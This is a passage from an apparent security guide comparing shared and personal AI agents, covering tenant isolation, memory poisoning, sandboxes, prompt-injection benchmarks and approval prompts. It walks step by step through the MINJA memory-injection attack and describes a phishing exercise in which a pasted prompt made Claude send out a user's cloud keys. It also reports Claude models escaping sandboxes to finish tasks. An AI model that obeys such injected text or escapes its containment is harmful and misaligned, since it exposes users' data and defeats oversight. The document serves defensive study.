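A silo costs more to run but limits the damage from a forgotten condition, since the query can only reach one tenant's database. Isolation can still fail if the system sends a request to the wrong silo. In the version AWS describes, each tenant's agent therefore checks the tenant ID in the user's token and rejects users from other tenants. An operator can also mix the patterns by customer, giving a bank its own silo and putting small shops in a pool.

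If a software company sells the office assistant to many firms and gives each a silo, each firm still needs a second layer of separation between its employees. Either row-level security keyed to the user or each employee's own delegated sign-in can provide it.

### Shared memory and caches

Users' data is easier to mix up in an agent's memory than in an invoice table, because the agent usually searches its memory by meaning rather than by an exact ID. A question about "the supplier dispute" may bring up a colleague's notes about a different dispute just because the wording is similar. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents (2026)* summarises MemLeak, a study by Mudgal and colleagues that traced leaks between synthetic users to searches over a shared memory. Any one of three measures stopped this kind of leak: giving each user a separate store, filtering the search by owner,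 or checking the owner of each result before it reached the model.

Each of the three fixes depends on different code working correctly. A filter fails if one search function omits it, so AWS enforces the separation twice in its clinic example. The agent stores memories under a name built from the plan, clinic and user. It also gets temporary credentials, valid for 15 minutes, that work only for that user's part of the memory. If the agent's code tries to access the wrong part, the memory service rejects the request.

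Caches can also leak one user's data to another. Suppose the assistant saves answers to common questions and looks them up only by the text of the question. When the payroll officer asks "What's on my calendar today?" and the intern asks the same a minute later, the intern gets the payroll officer's calendar. To prevent this, the lookup key has to include the user's identity as well as the question. An answer from the public holiday list can stay in a common cache, since everyone is allowed to see it.

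Restricting what users can read isn't enough if they can still write to a memory that others use. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an ordinary user can plant harmful records in a shared memory without special access. Their attack, MINJA, targets agents that save past requests with the model's reasoning, then retrieve the most similar ones as worked examples for new requests.

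In the hospital example, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a note claiming that A's data is now saved under B. The agent accepts this, begins its reasoning with the same claim, fetches B's data, and saves the question and reasoning to memory. The attacker repeats this, shortening the note slightly each time until it is gone. The agent keeps making the same false step because it uses the earlier records as examples. Eventually, its memory contains a normal-looking question about patient A with the false reasoning attached. When a doctor later asks a similar question, the agent retrieves that record and may follow its reasoning, fetching patient B's prescriptions.

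Dong and colleagues tested the attack on a shopping agent, a medical records agent and a general question-answering agent. On average, 98.2% of the attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the agents followed the planted reasoning in 76.8% of the attacks. The agents used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and newer models may be harder to fool. The attack works only if users share a memory. The researchers assume the agent decides whether to save a record based on feedback from the user who made the request, so an attacker can presumably approve their own poisoned records.

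Searching only the doctor's own records would have stopped the attack, because the attacker's records would never have reached the doctor. Dong and colleagues note that an attacker could still take over the doctor's account. Row-level security would have helped much less. A doctor who treats both patients may see both records, so the database would have no reason to refuse. (Someone can also poison a personal agent's memory, but that requires a different way in.)

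If each user has a separate memory, the agent can't use what it learned from one employee to help another. *Learning from Others, Acting for You (2026)* proposes ShareMem, which shares reusable experience between users and keeps personal preferences separate. This helps protect privacy more than it helps prevent poisoning, because a MINJA record looks like reusable experience. If the firm wants its assistant to learn from everyone, it would be safer to have a person review each lesson before it enters the shared memory, and to record who contributed it so that the firm can remove everything from a bad source.

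### One sandbox for each user or job

The shared assistant needs a sandbox for the code that charts spreadsheets, but a single sandbox doesn't keep employees apart. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* calls the sandbox the smallest unit of trust, because everything in a sandbox can reach everything else in it. If the payroll officer's salary spreadsheet and the intern's script share a sandbox, the script can read the salaries. Giving each employee a separate Linux account inside the sandbox doesn't help on Cloudflare's service, because every process there has administrator powers.

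Each user or each job should therefore have a separate sandbox. A sandbox per user can keep installed software and half-finished files between jobs. A sandbox per job also protects users from their own earlier jobs, for instance if a malicious file opened on Monday changed the programs that Tuesday's job would use. For an assistant that mostly makes charts, a new sandbox for each job is probably better, since there is little worth keeping. AWS starts a small virtual machine for each session, even when tenants share the rest of the system.

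The rule fails if the system opens the wrong sandbox. On Cloudflare's platform, each sandbox has a name, and anyone who sends a request with that name can reach its files. If the assistant takes the name from a web address, the intern may be able to open the payroll officer's sandbox by editing the address. Cloudflare advises developers to authenticate the user first and derive the name from that identity. Saved copies carry the same risk, because a sandbox restored from one contains all the files the earlier user left, including any passwords.

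Separation also has to cover a sandbox's output. If the intern's code produces a web page and the assistant displays it to the payroll officer at the assistant's usual web address, the page can use her login cookies and send requests in her name. Cloudflare recommends showing such pages on a domain that the main application doesn't use.

### Several people in one conversation

All of these defences assume that each request comes from one person. A shared agent in a Slack channel reads many people's messages in the same context, and the model interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested had no separate roles for different users. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* attributes much of the risk to training, because most models learn to talk with a single user rather than to track who is allowed to know what. It cites work by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models leaked private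 information in roughly 40% of meeting summaries, despite being told to protect it. Newer models may leak less, but even a much lower rate would be unacceptable for salaries or medical records.

The simplest defence is to give each person a separate conversation. When people need to talk to the agent together, the firm can limit it to data that everyone in the channel may see. In a channel with the payroll officer and an intern, the agent couldn't open the salary file, no matter who asked. The officer could still ask about salaries in a private conversation. The tools have to enforce this limit before any data reaches the model, using the current list of members, because someone who joins later can usually read the old messages.

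The same limit should apply to actions, so that the agent can act in a channel only with permissions that all of the channel's members have. Suppose the intern writes in the channel that the next budget report should also go to an outside address. A week later the finance manager asks the agent for the report, and the agent follows both messages using the manager's permissions. Token exchange wouldn't prevent this, because the request did come from the manager. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general risk, in which one user of a shared OpenClaw installation influances another's sessions through stored messages and state. The paper doesn't test it, but MINJA suggests it is realistic. With the limit in place, the intern can't use the manager's permissions. The manager has to request the report in a private conversation, where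 the intern's message isn't in the context.

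## How does the threat model change when an agent serves one person?

A threat model sets out what a system has to protect, who might attack it and how they could get in. For a shared agent, much of it concerns other users, such as an intern who wants to see the payroll officer's calendar or a customer who plants false records in a common memory. If the payroll officer has her own agent, with its own memory and her own sign-in, the intern can't use it. He can still try to attack it by sending her an email, which her agent will read.

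Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the same difference between two kinds of product. On the claude.ai website, Anthropic's model Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a container that lasts for one session. Anthropic's concern there is protecting its own infrastructure and isolating customers from one another, so most of the work before launch was ordinary network and server security. Claude Code and Claude Cowork run on the user's computer, where an attacker would target the user's own files and accounts.

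| | Shared agent | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Many users' records, the operator's credentials and servers | One person's mail, files, accounts and memory |
| Likely attackers | Other users, and outsiders who can reach the service | Anyone who can get text in front of the agent, and authors of malicious skills |
| Entry points | The chat window, common memory, documents and tool results | Mail, web pages, files, skills, chat messages and pasted prompts |
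| Authority | Usually a few fixed actions, under a service account or the caller's token | Often most of what the owner can do |
| Persistence | Often a single conversation, unless users share a memory | Months of memory and files, which the agent loads again each time it starts |
| Blast radius | Up to every user's data | Everything one person can reach |
| Supervisor | An operations or security team | The owner, who may have no technical training |

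An attack on a personal agent can expose other people's data. The payroll officer can open the salary file, so her agent can too, and one successful attack on the agent would expose all 1,000 salaries. An attack on the intern's agent would expose very little. In a shared service with a single service account, an attacker gets the same access whichever employee's session they start from.

Supervision is probably weaker for a personal agent. Claude Code used to ask permission before each command or file change, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of what a coding agent proposes is presumably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also reports that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew. Those users were mostly developers, who can read a shell command, whereas an accountant asked to approve one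 has little basis for refusing.

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox because that helped them complete a task. A customer-service agent that tries something unexpected can only combine the few actions its developers gave it. An agent with its owner's shell and browser has many more options, and some of them could delete files or send mail that the owner would have wanted to see first.

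### How attackers reach a personal agent

In their paper on OpenClaw, Jin and colleagues classify attackers by entry point. An attacker may send the agent a message, control a web page or document that it reads, publish a malicious skill, or connect a fake device to the gateway. Another user is a possible attacker only when people share the agent.

The mailbox is probably the easiest of these entry points, because anyone who knows the address can write to it. The purchasing officer's job involves suppliers she has never met, so her agent has to read their mail. It also opens their invoices and looks up their websites. A malicious supplier doesn't need an account at the firm, or any knowledge of the agent beyond a guess that it exists.

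Files can be dangerous before the agent reads them. A project folder for Claude Code may contain a settings file that defines a hook, which is a command that runs automatically at certain moments. Claude Code used to load this file at startup, before asking the developer whether to trust the folder. An attacker could put a hook in a code repository and wait for someone to download the repository for review. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three vulnerabilities of this general type to Anthropic, which fixed them by making Claude Code ignore a folder's settings until the user had agreed to trust the folder.

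An attacker may also reach the agent over the network. By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only from its own machine and requires a password or token. An owner who wants to reach the agent from a phone may open the gateway to a wider network, and a gateway on the public internet without a password would let any stranger use the owner's tools. Local connections can also be unsafe, because the owner's browser runs on the same machine. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the security firm Oasis that a malicious web page could take over a locally installed OpenClaw agent while its owner was browsing, with no browser plugin and no other action by the owner.

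Wang and colleagues attribute the larger attack surface of personal agents to their long-term memory, their access to the operating system and the skills that users install. Poisoned memory or a malicious skill can keep an attack going long after the agent has deleted the email that started it.

An attacker who hijacks one person's agent can use it to attack other people. For example, the purchasing officer's hijacked agent can email the payroll officer from the purchasing officer's real address, and the payroll officer's agent may trust that message more than one from a stranger. Separate agents in one firm are therefore still connected through the email their owners exchange.

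### OpenClaw's trust model

OpenClaw has only one trust boundary per gateway, so anyone allowed to message an agent shares its authority. Suppose an owner lets his sister message his agent to add things to the shopping list. If the agent can also run shell commands, she can ask it to read his tax folder. Her session key wouldn't stop her, because it only routes her messages.

Separate conversations are less private than they seem. By default, any OpenClaw agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can list, read and search the conversations of every other agent on the same gateway, including conversations with other people. A sandboxed agent can read only its own sessions and the ones it started, but unsandboxed agents can still read its transcripts. OpenClaw has settings that narrow this access, and it recommends separate gateways for people who might attack one another.

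A group chat creates a similar gap. The owner can list the people who may give the agent instructions. By default, when a stranger messages OpenClaw directly, it sends them a pairing code and ignores their messages until the owner approves them. But the list determines only who can start the agent. Unless the owner changes another setting, quoted messages and earlier posts from people who aren't on the list still reach the model when an approved person replies to them. An attacker in a group chat could post an instruction and wait for the owner to ask the agent for a summary.

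OpenClaw accepts a company agent that a team shares if everyone on the team is inside the same trust boundary and the agent does only business work. The agent should run on its own machine, with its own accounts, and nobody should sign it in to a personal Google account or password manager. A purchasing team of five might meet these conditions, but the whole firm of 1,000 wouldn't, because the payroll officer and the interns have no reason to trust one another with salary data.

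The design's advantage is that it is easy to understand. An owner can ask who is able to message the agent and assume that all of them can use everything it has. Its weakness is that a trusted colleague with no bad intentions may still forward a document that contains an attacker's instructions.

### Is prompt injection a vulnerability?

OpenClaw's developers normally take no action on a security report that shows only a prompt injection. The reporter also has to show that the attack got past a control, such as a login check, a tool policy or a sandbox. The weak check on gateway settings recorded in the OSV database counts, for example, because it let the model change settings that the developers meant to protect.

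One reason for this rule is that attackers can manipulate every current model to some degree, and OpenClaw's developers can't repair the models it uses, which come from many companies. If each successful injection counted as a vulnerability in OpenClaw, anyone could file a new one by rewording an email, and the volunteers who read the reports would have less time for broken login checks. The rule also fits OpenClaw's order of defences, which is to decide who can talk to the agent, then limit what it can do, and assume that somebody will manipulate the model anyway. Under that approach, it makes sense to judge an injection by how much damage it could do.

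The main difficulty is that a default installation has few controls to get past. OpenClaw's sandbox is optional, and the agent runs commands on the host machine without asking the owner. If a malicious email makes the agent copy the owner's private documents to a stranger's server, the agent may not have broken any policy, because the owner never set one. OpenClaw's developers could then close a security report about the attack, even though the documents were stolen. They describe the lack of approval prompts as a deliberate choice for a single trusted user. This makes the agent more convenient, but that same user is harmed when a prompt injection succeeds.

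The rule also means that a company that judges software by its published vulnerabilities would find the broken checks but miss the injections, which may well be the more common way to lose data. Some of OpenClaw's own code defends against injection by marking outside text as untrusted before passing it to the model, and by removing strings that could make the text look like a message from the system. A fault in that code would be worth fixing even if the only demonstration were an injection.

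On balance, the rule is reasonable for sorting bug reports but a poor guide to whether an installation is safe. It would be much easier to defend if the sandbox were on by default, because most harmful injections would then have to break through a control and so would count under the rule.

### The pasted-prompt exercise

Instead of hiding instructions in an email, an attacker may be able to persuade the agent's owner to enter them. In February 2026, during a controlled exercise at Anthropic, a researcher messaged an employee asking for help running something and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like ordinary setup instructions, but one step was to read the file holding the employee's login keys for Amazon's cloud, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the keys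 out 24 times.

With 24 successes in 25 runs, the true success rate for this prompt is probably between about 80% and nearly 100%. The result doesn't measure how many employees would paste such a prompt, because the researcher reported only one phishing success. It also covers only one prompt, which the researcher presumably wrote with some care. Still, the model offered almost no protection once the prompt was in the user's message.

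Many defences against prompt injection compare what the agent is about to do with what the user wants. Suppose the purchasing officer asks for a summary of a supplier's email, and the email contains an instruction to forward last year's contracts. Forwarding contracts isn't part of summarising an email, so a classifier could detect the mismatch. In the exercise, the employee's own message asked for the upload, so there would be no mismatch to detect.

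Making the check stricter wouldn't easily fix it. Developers sometimes ask an agent to read a credentials file and send its contents somewhere, for example when they set up a new server. A model that refused all such requests would block this work too. If it asked for confirmation each time, an employee who had already agreed to help a colleague would probably confirm. Anthropic compares the model to a human contractor, who would have followed the same script.

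A limit that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions would have stopped the theft. If the credentials file had been outside the folders the agent could open, Claude couldn't have sent it. Egress control, a rule enforced outside the model on where data may go, could have blocked the upload.

The attack would be much less useful against a shared agent. If someone persuades a shop's customer to paste a malicious prompt into the support chat, the agent can probably reach little beyond that customer's orders. The same trick works on a personal agent because the attacker wants the user's access.

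After the exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The staff then added a unique marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### How well current models resist injection

Anthropic's earlier reference point was Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic reported that attacks on the model in Agent Red Teaming, a test by the security company Gray Swan, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate after 100 would have been about 9.5%. The lower reported rate suggests that some tasks are hard to attack however often someone tries, while others are much easier than average.

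According to TechFeed, Anthropic has since retired that test because its models were close to perfect on it. The replacement, IPI (indirect prompt injection), has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating graphical programs. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and two government institutes, one British and one American. Results from the two tests aren't comparable, so the figures for Opus 4.7 and later models don't form a trend.

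Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026:

| Model | Attacks that succeed within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |

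On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic helped design the test and may have trained its models with similar attacks in mind, so the gap between its models and its competitors' should be interpreted with some caution.

Gray Swan's own Frontier Hazard Tracker provides a newer comparison. It includes Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attacks succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, succeeded 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1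 Pro.

The model therefore matters more than most other settings on a personal agent, and the owner often chooses it. Someone who runs OpenClaw with a downloadable model, perhaps to keep their mail from a large AI company, may make that mail far easier for a stranger to steal. OpenClaw warns against using small or old models for agents that have tools or read untrusted messages. In a shared service, the operator chooses one model for everybody and can test it first.

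Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and on 2.09% once Anthropic had added its safeguards. In the browser, the figure before safeguards was about 31%. The same model scored far lower on IPI, at 0.5%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar pattern in OpenAI's results, with a low failure rate for attacks typed into the chat and a higher one for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. A personal agent spends much of its time reading such content, including mail and web pages.

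Opus 5 did much better in the browser. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. With a sample of that size, the true success rate for attacks in scenarios of that kind could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers will also look for methods that the test didn't include. The Decoder notes that OpenAI said in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

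Developers now use automated attackers to find weaknesses before release. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company trained a model to invent stronger attacks because its latest models already scored near the maximum on the commonly used tests. However, the number of attacks a developer has tried is a poor measure of how well its model will resist new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study in which researchers ran two attack programs against a small model. One program found 7,132 successful attacks and the other found 4,282, and the researchers retrained the model separately on each set. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger set in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the smaller set. The researchers think the larger set was mostly the same few tricks in different words.

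Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose tasks they knew to be vulnerable, but the larger set did worse in three of the four setups. As a defence, they then trained an agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. Ready-made attacks on a standard set of tasks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. The check would also be of little use against a pasted prompt, because the harmful action there does serve the request as written.

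### 1,000 agents and one shared service

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of fully compromising any one agent. This figure is illustrative, and nobody has measured the real one. If 1,000 employees share one agent, there is a 1% chance each year that all of them are exposed, so the expected number of people exposed is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 a year. With 1,000 separate agents, each of which exposes one person, the expected number is also 10.

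The years look very different, however. With the shared service, nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year the attacker gets everything. With separate agents whose compromises are independent, the chance that at least one falls in a given year is

1 − 0.99<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 99.996%.

In about 97% of years, the attacker would compromise between 4 and 17 of them. The firm would have an incident roughly every five weeks, so it would need people who can cut off an agent's access, find out what the agent sent and restore a clean copy. The firm can prepare for these incidents and get better at handling them. It may not survive losing all 1,000 mailboxes at once. That is a good reason to prefer separate agents, even though the average loss is the same.

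That average assumes that each personal agent gives an attacker no more than the shared service would have given for the same employee. If the shared service handles only mail and calendars, while a personal agent also reaches files, saved passwords and a browser signed in to the bank, a compromise might do five times as much damage per person. The expected damage would then be equivalent to 50 exposures a year instead of 10, and the firm would have to cut each agent's yearly chance of compromise from 1% to 0.2% to bring it back to 10. Overlapping access has a similar effect. If each employee can open confidential material about 20 colleagues, ten compromised agents could expose up to 200 people.

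The agents also aren't independent. A firm would probably give everybody the same program, the same model and the same updates, so one flaw could let an attacker into all 1,000. Suppose that half of each agent's 1% risk comes from such a common flaw and the other half from causes that affect one agent at a time:

| Arrangement | Expected people exposed per year | Chance of at least one exposure | Chance that all 1,000 are exposed at once |
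|---|---|---|---|
| One shared service, 1% | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| Separate agents, 1% each, independent | 10 | 99.996% | Practically zero |
| Separate agents, 0.5% each plus a 0.5% common flaw | 10 | 99.3% | 0.5% |
| Separate agents, 0.1% each, independent | 1 | 63% | Practically zero |

With the shared flaw, separate agents halve the chance of losing everything, a much smaller benefit than if the agents failed independently. Using different models or staggering updates would reduce the overlap in flaws, but the firm would have more versions to test, and some employees would get a weaker model.

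There is also no reason to think that a shared service and a personal agent have the same 1% chance. An attacker gains more from the shared service and will spend more effort on it, but a professional team looks after it, and it may offer fewer actions. The risk depends heavily on whose authority the agent uses.

An attacker might send the same malicious email to all 1,000 employees. If each agent that reads it has a 0.2% chance of obeying, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5, about two agents would obey. If each agent acts with its owner's sign-in, the attacker gets about two mailboxes. A shared assistant that uses each employee's own token would also expose about two. But if the shared assistant uses a service account that can open every mailbox, a success on any one of the 1,000 attempts exposes all 1,000 mailboxes. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 86%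 of the time. They aren't quite independent, because the same model reads the same email each time, so the real probability would be lower. It could still be far higher than the 1% assumed in the simple comparison.

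## What kind of sandbox does a personal agent need?

When the purchasing officer's agent writes a script to compare invoice prices, a sandbox can limit the damage the script does to the machine it runs on, but not what the agent does through her accounts. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) gives the example of an owner who asks an agent to organise old email. The agent decides that much of it has expired and deletes it, which even the strongest sandbox wouldn't prevent.

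*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) separates two jobs that a sandbox can do. The first is to protect the computer from the code inside, for example by stopping a script from installing malware or deleting family photographs. The second is to keep data inside the sandbox from leaving over the network, and to keep the agent from attacking other machines. Every kind of sandbox does the first job to some degree, but the second depends mostly on network rules, which an owner can add to almost any kind of sandbox.

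### What each boundary shares with its surroundings

Sandboxes differ mainly in what the code inside shares with everything outside. The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file or use the network, a program must send the kernel a request called a system call. If the agent's code and the owner's files depend on the same kernel, a flaw in that kernel may let the code bypass every rule the kernel enforces.

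The simplest way to isolate a personal agent is to run it under a separate user account on the owner's laptop. The kernel then blocks the agent from opening her private files. The agent still shares the kernel, installed programs and network connection with her, and it can read any file that is open to all accounts. But it can't work on her documents until she copies them to a shared folder or changes their permissions.

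A process sandbox restricts a program and everything it starts, even when they run under the owner's own account. macOS includes one called Seatbelt. On Linux, bubblewrap gives a program its own view of the file system, which can leave out most folders. Landlock limits the folders and network ports a program can use, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp. The kernel enforces rules that can be set in advance, such as which folders are readable, and a supervising program handles decisions that depend on what the code does as it runs, such as which website it contacts. In ten checks, the sandbox allowed or refused each action as its rules required. The design assumes that the kernel is sound, so it does not protect against kernel flaws.

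A container gives code its own files, process list and network settings, so it looks like a separate computer from the inside. Docker is the best-known tool for making containers. The host's kernel still enforces the separation, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug affecting one container therefore affects all of them. On a laptop that runs only one container, such a bug would put the owner's files at risk.

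gVisor adds a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and answers the system calls of the code inside, so that code has much less contact with the host's kernel. An attacker who finds a flaw in gVisor usually needs another one to take over the host. The detour costs some speed. In the healthcare deployment that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads about 20 to 40% slower. Each reply from the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so users would hardly have noticed. A coding agent that compiles a large program might slow down more.

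A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware provided by a program called a hypervisor. Code that takes over this kernel controls only the virtual machine, and it must exploit a flaw in the hypervisor to reach the host. A full virtual machine simulates an entire PC, often with a screen, and can run a Windows desktop. A microVM such as Firecracker leaves out most simulated devices, so it starts faster and gives an attacker less to probe. According to *Tide* (2026), hosted agent platforms now run each agent in its own microVM, because one physical machine serves many customers and a container is too weak to separate them.

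An isolate shares more than a container does, because many isolates can run inside one copy of a language runtime, such as the program that executes JavaScript. Code in an isolate can't make system calls directly, so kernel flaws are hard to reach. But a flaw in the runtime could expose every isolate in the same process.

A separate computer, such as an old laptop or a rented server, shares no kernel, memory or disk with the owner's main machine. The two may still share a network and any accounts the owner signs in to on both. For instance, an agent on a spare laptop at home could probably reach the family's backup drive. The owner also has to pay for the machine and keep it updated.

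| Boundary | Start time | Memory cost | What can run inside | What a kernel flaw would expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | No extra time | Almost none | Any program on the machine | The whole machine |
| Process sandbox | About 6 ms | Almost none | Most programs, within the set limits | The whole machine |
| Container | About 300 ms | Small, beyond the programs themselves | Most Linux programs | The host and every container on it |
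| gVisor | About 200 ms | A second kernel, running as a program | Most Linux programs, some of them slower | The container, if the flaw is in gVisor; the host too, if its own kernel has a flaw the code can reach |
| MicroVM | About 100 ms to a few hundred | The memory set aside for it, including a kernel | Linux programs, usually without a screen | That microVM |
| Full virtual machine | Seconds | Gigabytes | A complete operating system with desktop programs | That virtual machine |
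| Isolate | A few ms | A few megabytes | Code in the languages the runtime supports | The host, though the code can't call its kernel directly |
| Separate computer | None if it stays on | A whole computer | Anything the hardware supports | That computer |

Wang and Zheng list the start times for process sandboxes, containers and gVisor, and the lower figure for microVMs. They measured only their own sandbox and Docker, and Docker took about 44 times as long to start. *Tracekit Box* reports a start time in the low hundreds of milliseconds for Firecracker. The numbers for isolates and full virtual machines come from the vendors, Cloudflare and Oxide. The memory entries without numbers are rough descriptions, because memory use depends mostly on what the agent runs.

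Start time matters most if every command gets a new sandbox. Wang and Zheng note that an agent may run code dozens of times a minute. At 30 commands a minute, Docker would add about 9 seconds of waiting per minute, and their sandbox would add about 0.2 seconds. An owner can avoid the delay by starting one container in the morning and running every command in it, but this gives up the protection of a new sandbox for each command.

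For an agent that runs all day, memory is probably a tighter constraint than processor time. *TideSand* (2026) tracked two agent tasks and found that they used the processor in bursts but kept their memory occupied between bursts. A virtual machine with 4 gigabytes would take up a quarter of the memory on a 16-gigabyte laptop, even while its agent waited for a reply from the model.

*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) relays tests from that year in which ordinary virtual machines were not enough to contain a model with strong cyber skills. Few owners will build anything stronger, and most may not need to. *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026), a security engineer's overview, suggests that off-the-shelf sandboxes may be enough for coding agents on a laptop, whereas a laboratory that tests models' hacking abilities needs several layers of defence and monitoring. A personal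 agent normally has no reason to attack its own sandbox, but an attacker's email could instruct it to. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the virtual machine alone if a company's most valuable passwords are on the same machine.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its three main agent products, depending on where the code runs, which files the agent needs and whether the user can judge a command.

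claude.ai uses gVisor to isolate the temporary container on Anthropic's servers, and it doesn't ask the user to approve commands. Anthropic has to protect its servers and its other customers, so it needs a strong boundary whatever the user knows. But the agent can't reach the user's own files and has no lasting workspace. The purchasing officer could upload a spreadsheet and get a chart back, but she would have to upload the new version next week.

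Claude Code would be of little use to a developer under those limits, since it has to edit the project and run its tests on the developer's machine. Anthropic assumed that most users could judge a shell command, so it launched the product with approval prompts and no sandbox. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the prompts.

Anthropic then added a process sandbox, which uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The agent can still read files, but it can write only inside the project folder, and the sandbox blocks the network by default. Permission prompts fell by 84% because harmless commands could run without approval. The limits also apply to every program that a command starts, according to Anthropic's documentation, and a proxy outside the sandbox prompts the user before allowing a new site. The user has to switch the sandbox on, and on Windows it runs only in the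 Linux environment that Windows offers.

A process outside this sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the limits, and a tired user or a persuasive injected instruction may cause it to run a command without them. That may be acceptable for developers, who sometimes have good reasons to make an exception.

Claude Cowork does office work on a desktop computer, and an accountant probably couldn't tell a command that deletes temporary files from one that deletes the accounts. Anthropic therefore wanted a limit that never depends on the user's answer, and it put the agent in a full virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The machine contains the folder that the user has chosen and a settings folder, and nothing else from the computer is visible inside. The user's credentials stay outside. (Anthropic later moved the control loop out of the virtual machine but kept code execution inside.)

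A folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The purchasing officer might make signed contracts read-only and let the agent add files to the invoice folder but not delete any. In a company, administrators can also restrict which folders employees may share. MCP servers that the user installs locally run outside the virtual machine, on the computer itself, so each has to be as trustworthy as any other program she installs.

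| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | Anyone | A developer | An office worker |
| Where code runs | Anthropic's servers | The developer's computer | The user's computer |
| Boundary | gVisor container for one session | Process sandbox, with approvals | Full virtual machine |
| Files at risk | Those in the container | The project folder, and anything else the agent can read | The folders the user shares |
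| Must the user judge commands? | No | Yes, for exceptions | No |
| Main cost | No lasting workspace | The user's attention | Starting and running a virtual machine |

Anthropic concludes that a product needs stronger isolation when its users are less able to supervise it. This explains well why Claude Code and Cowork are isolated differently. It explains less about claude.ai, which would need a strong boundary to protect other customers even if every user were a security expert. It may also overestimate how well developers supervise an agent, since they can read its commands but may not do so.

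Anthropic also advises developers to use established sandboxes where they can. gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors worked as intended across its products. The failures were in components the company had written itself, including a proxy that let data leave through a permitted domain.

### Approval prompts and automatic approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that Claude Code's users accept 97% of permission prompts, up from the earlier 93%. However, users rejected 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual commands. People seem willing to say no when a question is rare and easy to understand.

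Anthropic paid a research company to test whether people notice dangerous commands. During each coding session, the company replaced one permission prompt with the text of a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 professional testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. Still, nothing in the study suggests that an ordinary user would catch most dangerous commands.

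Many developers also turn the prompts off. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks.

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a second model, called a classifier, that approves or blocks actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

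1. The harness lets some actions through without a check, including reading files and editing files inside the project.
2. It sends any other action to the classifier, along with the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls. It leaves out the agent's own explanations, which might talk the classifier into a wrong decision, and the tool results, which might contain an injected instruction.
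3. The classifier gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to turn to the user.

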